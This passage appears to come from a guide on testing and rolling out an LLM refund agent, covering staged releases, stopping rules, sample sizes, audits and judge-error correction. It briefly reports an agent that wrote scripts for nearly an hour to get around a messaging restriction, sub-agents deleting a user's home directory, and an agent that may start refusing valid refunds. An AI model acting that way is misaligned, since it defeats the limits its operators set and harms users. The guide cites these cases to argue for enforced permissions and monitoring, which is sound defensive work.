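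The shop could also collect 5,000 cases in three days by giving the new version half the traffic. The same number of customers would be exposed, but all of them would have used the new version before the first late failures appeared. At 5% of the traffic, the shop would have time to stop the release when those failures appeared, so fewer customers would be exposed.

Staff need to know in advance what would make them stop the test. The shop might go back to the old version if the agent pays a stranger, makes two double payments, or gets errors from more than 5% of its tool calls. Lonkar recommends naming someone with the authority to stop the test. That person should be able to act without waiting for a meeting, because the agent could keep sending money in the meantime.

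Staff can check fixed limits like these every day, but they should approve the release only at the planned end, unless they use a confidence sequence. The shop fixes the size of an audit in advance for the same reason.

Going back to the old version doesn't recover money the new one has already sent. The shop needs a list of every payment the new version made, and staff to correct the wrong ones. If the agent saves notes about customers, those may need restoring too. The shop should practise these steps on the test system before the release.

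### A release with conflicting results

At the end of the 5% stage, the shop compares the new version's 5,000 cases with 5,000 randomly chosen cases from the old one. Suppose it knows the true result of every case.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve tasks passed, out of 200 | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| Average rating | 4.1 stars | 4.2 stars | +0.1 stars |
| Live cases resolved | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.5 points |

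Neither the gain on the evaluation nor the rise in ratings is good evidence that more customers are getting the right refund. The gain is only four tasks, and its margin of error is about 5 points even when both versions run on the same tasks. The ratings come from customers who chose to answer, and may have risen because the new version is friendlier.

The 95% margin for the live difference is

1.96 × √(0.785 × 0.215 / 5,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) ≈ 1.6 points,

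so the interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. The shop decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 1 point. If the whole interval were above −1, it could widen the release, and if the whole interval were below −1, it should reject the version. Here −1 is inside the interval, so the test is inconclusive and the release isn't justified yet.

The test hasn't ruled out that the new version fails 3,100 more customers a month. The difference isn't statistically significant, since the interval includes zero, but a small enough test would find no significant difference between almost any two versions. Lonkar also recommends keeping the old version after an inconclusive result, and recording that result separately from a rejection because developers may want to try the idea again.

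With 5,000 cases per version, this rule would pass a new version that is as good as the old one only about 24% of the time, and one that is 2 points better about 97% of the time. To give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need about 25,000 cases per version. It could collect them in a month at 25% of traffic, but if the loss really is 1.5 points, that would mean about 375 extra failures. Since the best estimate is already a loss, staff should first read the new version's failed cases and look for something to fix. The fixed version then needs its own test.

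Checking every outcome also takes a lot of staff time, nearly 1,700 hours for 10,000 cases at ten minutes each. Staff could instead audit 1,000 random cases from each version and combine the results with the LLM judge's verdicts on the rest. That would reduce the work to about 330 hours but increase the margin of error from 1.6 to about 2.8 points.

As in any audit of a new version, the shop has to measure the judge's errors again. Lonkar simulated the difference this makes, using series of ten proposed updates, some harmful, and an evaluator that overrated every update. A rule that ignored the overrating accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series. A rule that measured the overrating and subtracted it accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 samples per measurement it also rejected about a third of the good ones. The simulation used no real agents, so it illustrates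 the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

The shop can also release the agent with more human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents that audit medical records, with a person taking over a case when the agent's stated confidence is low. Two agents had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The result depends on an assumption about how often reviewers are right, but it shows that the agent that is more accurate on its own may need more human review. The shop could have staff approve the larger refunds the new version proposes, and then test the agent and staff together.

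### Rare but severe failures

Some failures are too serious to average with the rest. Suppose the refund agent could be tricked into giving a stranger a customer's home address. The shop runs it 3,000 times and this never happens. The highest failure rate p that is reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.1%. With 100,000 cases a month, that still allows 100 such failures. To bring the limit down to one a month, the shop would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

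The calculation assumes 3,000 different cases like those in live use, not repeated runs of one task. Ratings are no better at catching rare failures. If ten customers a month had their addresses exposed and 4% of customers left ratings, the shop would usually get no rating from any of the ten, and the success rate would move by only 0.01 percentage points.

Targeted tests are more informative. If the agent resists 500 different staged attempts, the same formula gives a failure rate below about 0.6% per attempt. At one serious attempt a month, thieves would succeed less than once every 14 years on average. But real thieves may be more inventive than the shop's testers, and they will try more often if they find a method that works.

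Limiting the agent's permissions helps even against methods nobody has thought of. The payment system can block any refund larger than what the customer paid, any second refund for the same item and any payment to a new card. The address is safest if the agent has no tool that can read it.

These limits should be in the software rather than the prompt. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents. One described how thousands of sub-agents deleted a user's home directory after their context overflowed and they lost their instructions. Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on sending messages. The shop therefore also has to test that its limits work.

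Staff should also investigate every severe incident and every serious attempt that the software blocked. Blocked attempts are likely to be more common than completed failures, so they can give an earlier warning. If the agent tried to pay a new card twice last month and 40 times this month, something has changed, even though no money was lost. One confirmed severe failure should pause the rollout, even if the averages are good.

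### Keeping the evidence up to date

Developers can turn each failure in live use into a test. Wilinski and Balocco recommend logging data in the form the agent received it, so that this takes little work. To test a single decision, developers can replay the recorded tool outputs without sending a real email or payment again.

The new test belongs in the regression or capability set, not in the reserve set, because developers have already seen it. The shop can refill the reserve from its monthly audit, which already contains random cases with checked outcomes. It could randomly set aside 50 of these cases before developers see any of them, and let developers learn from the rest.

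The shop also has to repeat its audit when a change could make the old results misleading.

| Change | Why the old audit may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | The agent may make different mistakes |
| New judge, or a new model behind it | The judge's error rate may have changed |
| New products, customers or refund policy | The mix of cases or the right answers may have changed |
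| Unexplained shift in tool calls | The agent or its tasks may have changed without anyone noticing |

When a provider updates its model, an agent can behave differently even though its developers have changed nothing. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". The shop should therefore run its regression set every week, even when it has no release planned. *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that diagnose problems in recommendation systems, reports that its developers test their prompts against past results before they upgrade a model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching for shifts in the pattern of tool calls to detect unannounced changes. A small monthly audit is still useful, since an agent can start refusing valid refunds without using its tools any differently.

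Developers could tune the prompt using thumbs ratings and the LLM judge, and the shop could decide on releases using the ledger and the audit, so that the same evidence isn't used for both. If developers also learn from the failures found in the audit, the next version needs a fresh audit.

### What teams do in practice

Most teams rely on people to evaluate their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed developers of agents that companies were using or piloting between April and November 2025. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% LLM judges and 42% fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the confident ones, similar to the audits described earlier.

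The surveyed teams also limited what their agents could do. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could only read data, and about half served their company's own employees, who could catch mistakes more easily. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken its agent. These figures come from volunteers, many of whom came from the researchers' networks, and may already be out of date.

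Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 people who build software-engineering agents. Eighteen interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's work was good. One got different scores from two runs of the same setup and couldn't tell whether the cause was chance or a fault. In the survey, 78% said it was effective to layer tests and keep updating them, and 81% said the same of enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt. These are opinions, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured whether teams that follow these practices release better agents.

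Informal checks also remain common. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products with language models, 12 participants described starting with "vibe checks", in which they try out the system without formal measures. This is a sensible way to find obvious faults, but it can't detect a drop in success rate from 80% to 78.5%.

Live comparisons are becoming easier to run. In November 2026, the monitoring company Datadog added a tool for comparing agent versions on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). A company still has to choose which outcome to compare and the largest loss it will accept.

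### A minimum for small teams

A small company might object that it doesn't have the traffic for any of this. With 300 cases a month, an A/B test that gave each version half of them would have a margin of about 9 points after a month. Collecting 25,000 cases per version would take nearly 14 years. The objection is right about A/B tests for small differences, but a small company can check a much larger share of its cases by hand. For about two working days a month, plus extra time for releases, it could do the following:

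- Keep 30 to 50 test tasks, mostly from real failures, and run each three times before every change. Anthropic recommends starting with a set of about this size.
- Audit 50 random cases a month, which takes about eight hours. One month's result has a margin of about 11 points, but six months of results for the same version have a margin of about 4.5.
- Read every complaint and every run with a tool error.
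- Put firm limits on what the agent can pay without approval.

When the company releases a new version, staff can approve every refund decision, including refusals, in the first 50 cases and record whether the agent's proposal was right. This protects customers and produces checked results. Staff can compare each refund amount with the policy immediately, then look up the payment 30 days later.

The company also needs a stopping rule. If the old version gets 80% of proposals right, the company could withdraw the new one when 16 or more of the 50 are wrong. It would then withdraw an equally good version about 3% of the time. It would withdraw a version that got 60% right about 90% of the time, but one that got 70% right only 43% of the time.

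The company will therefore miss some moderate losses, and it should say so instead of reporting that the new version is just as good. The monthly audits will gradually narrow the uncertainty. Until then, an undetected loss of 5 points would affect about 15 customers a month. Staff could correct that many cases by hand if the customers complain or an audit finds them.
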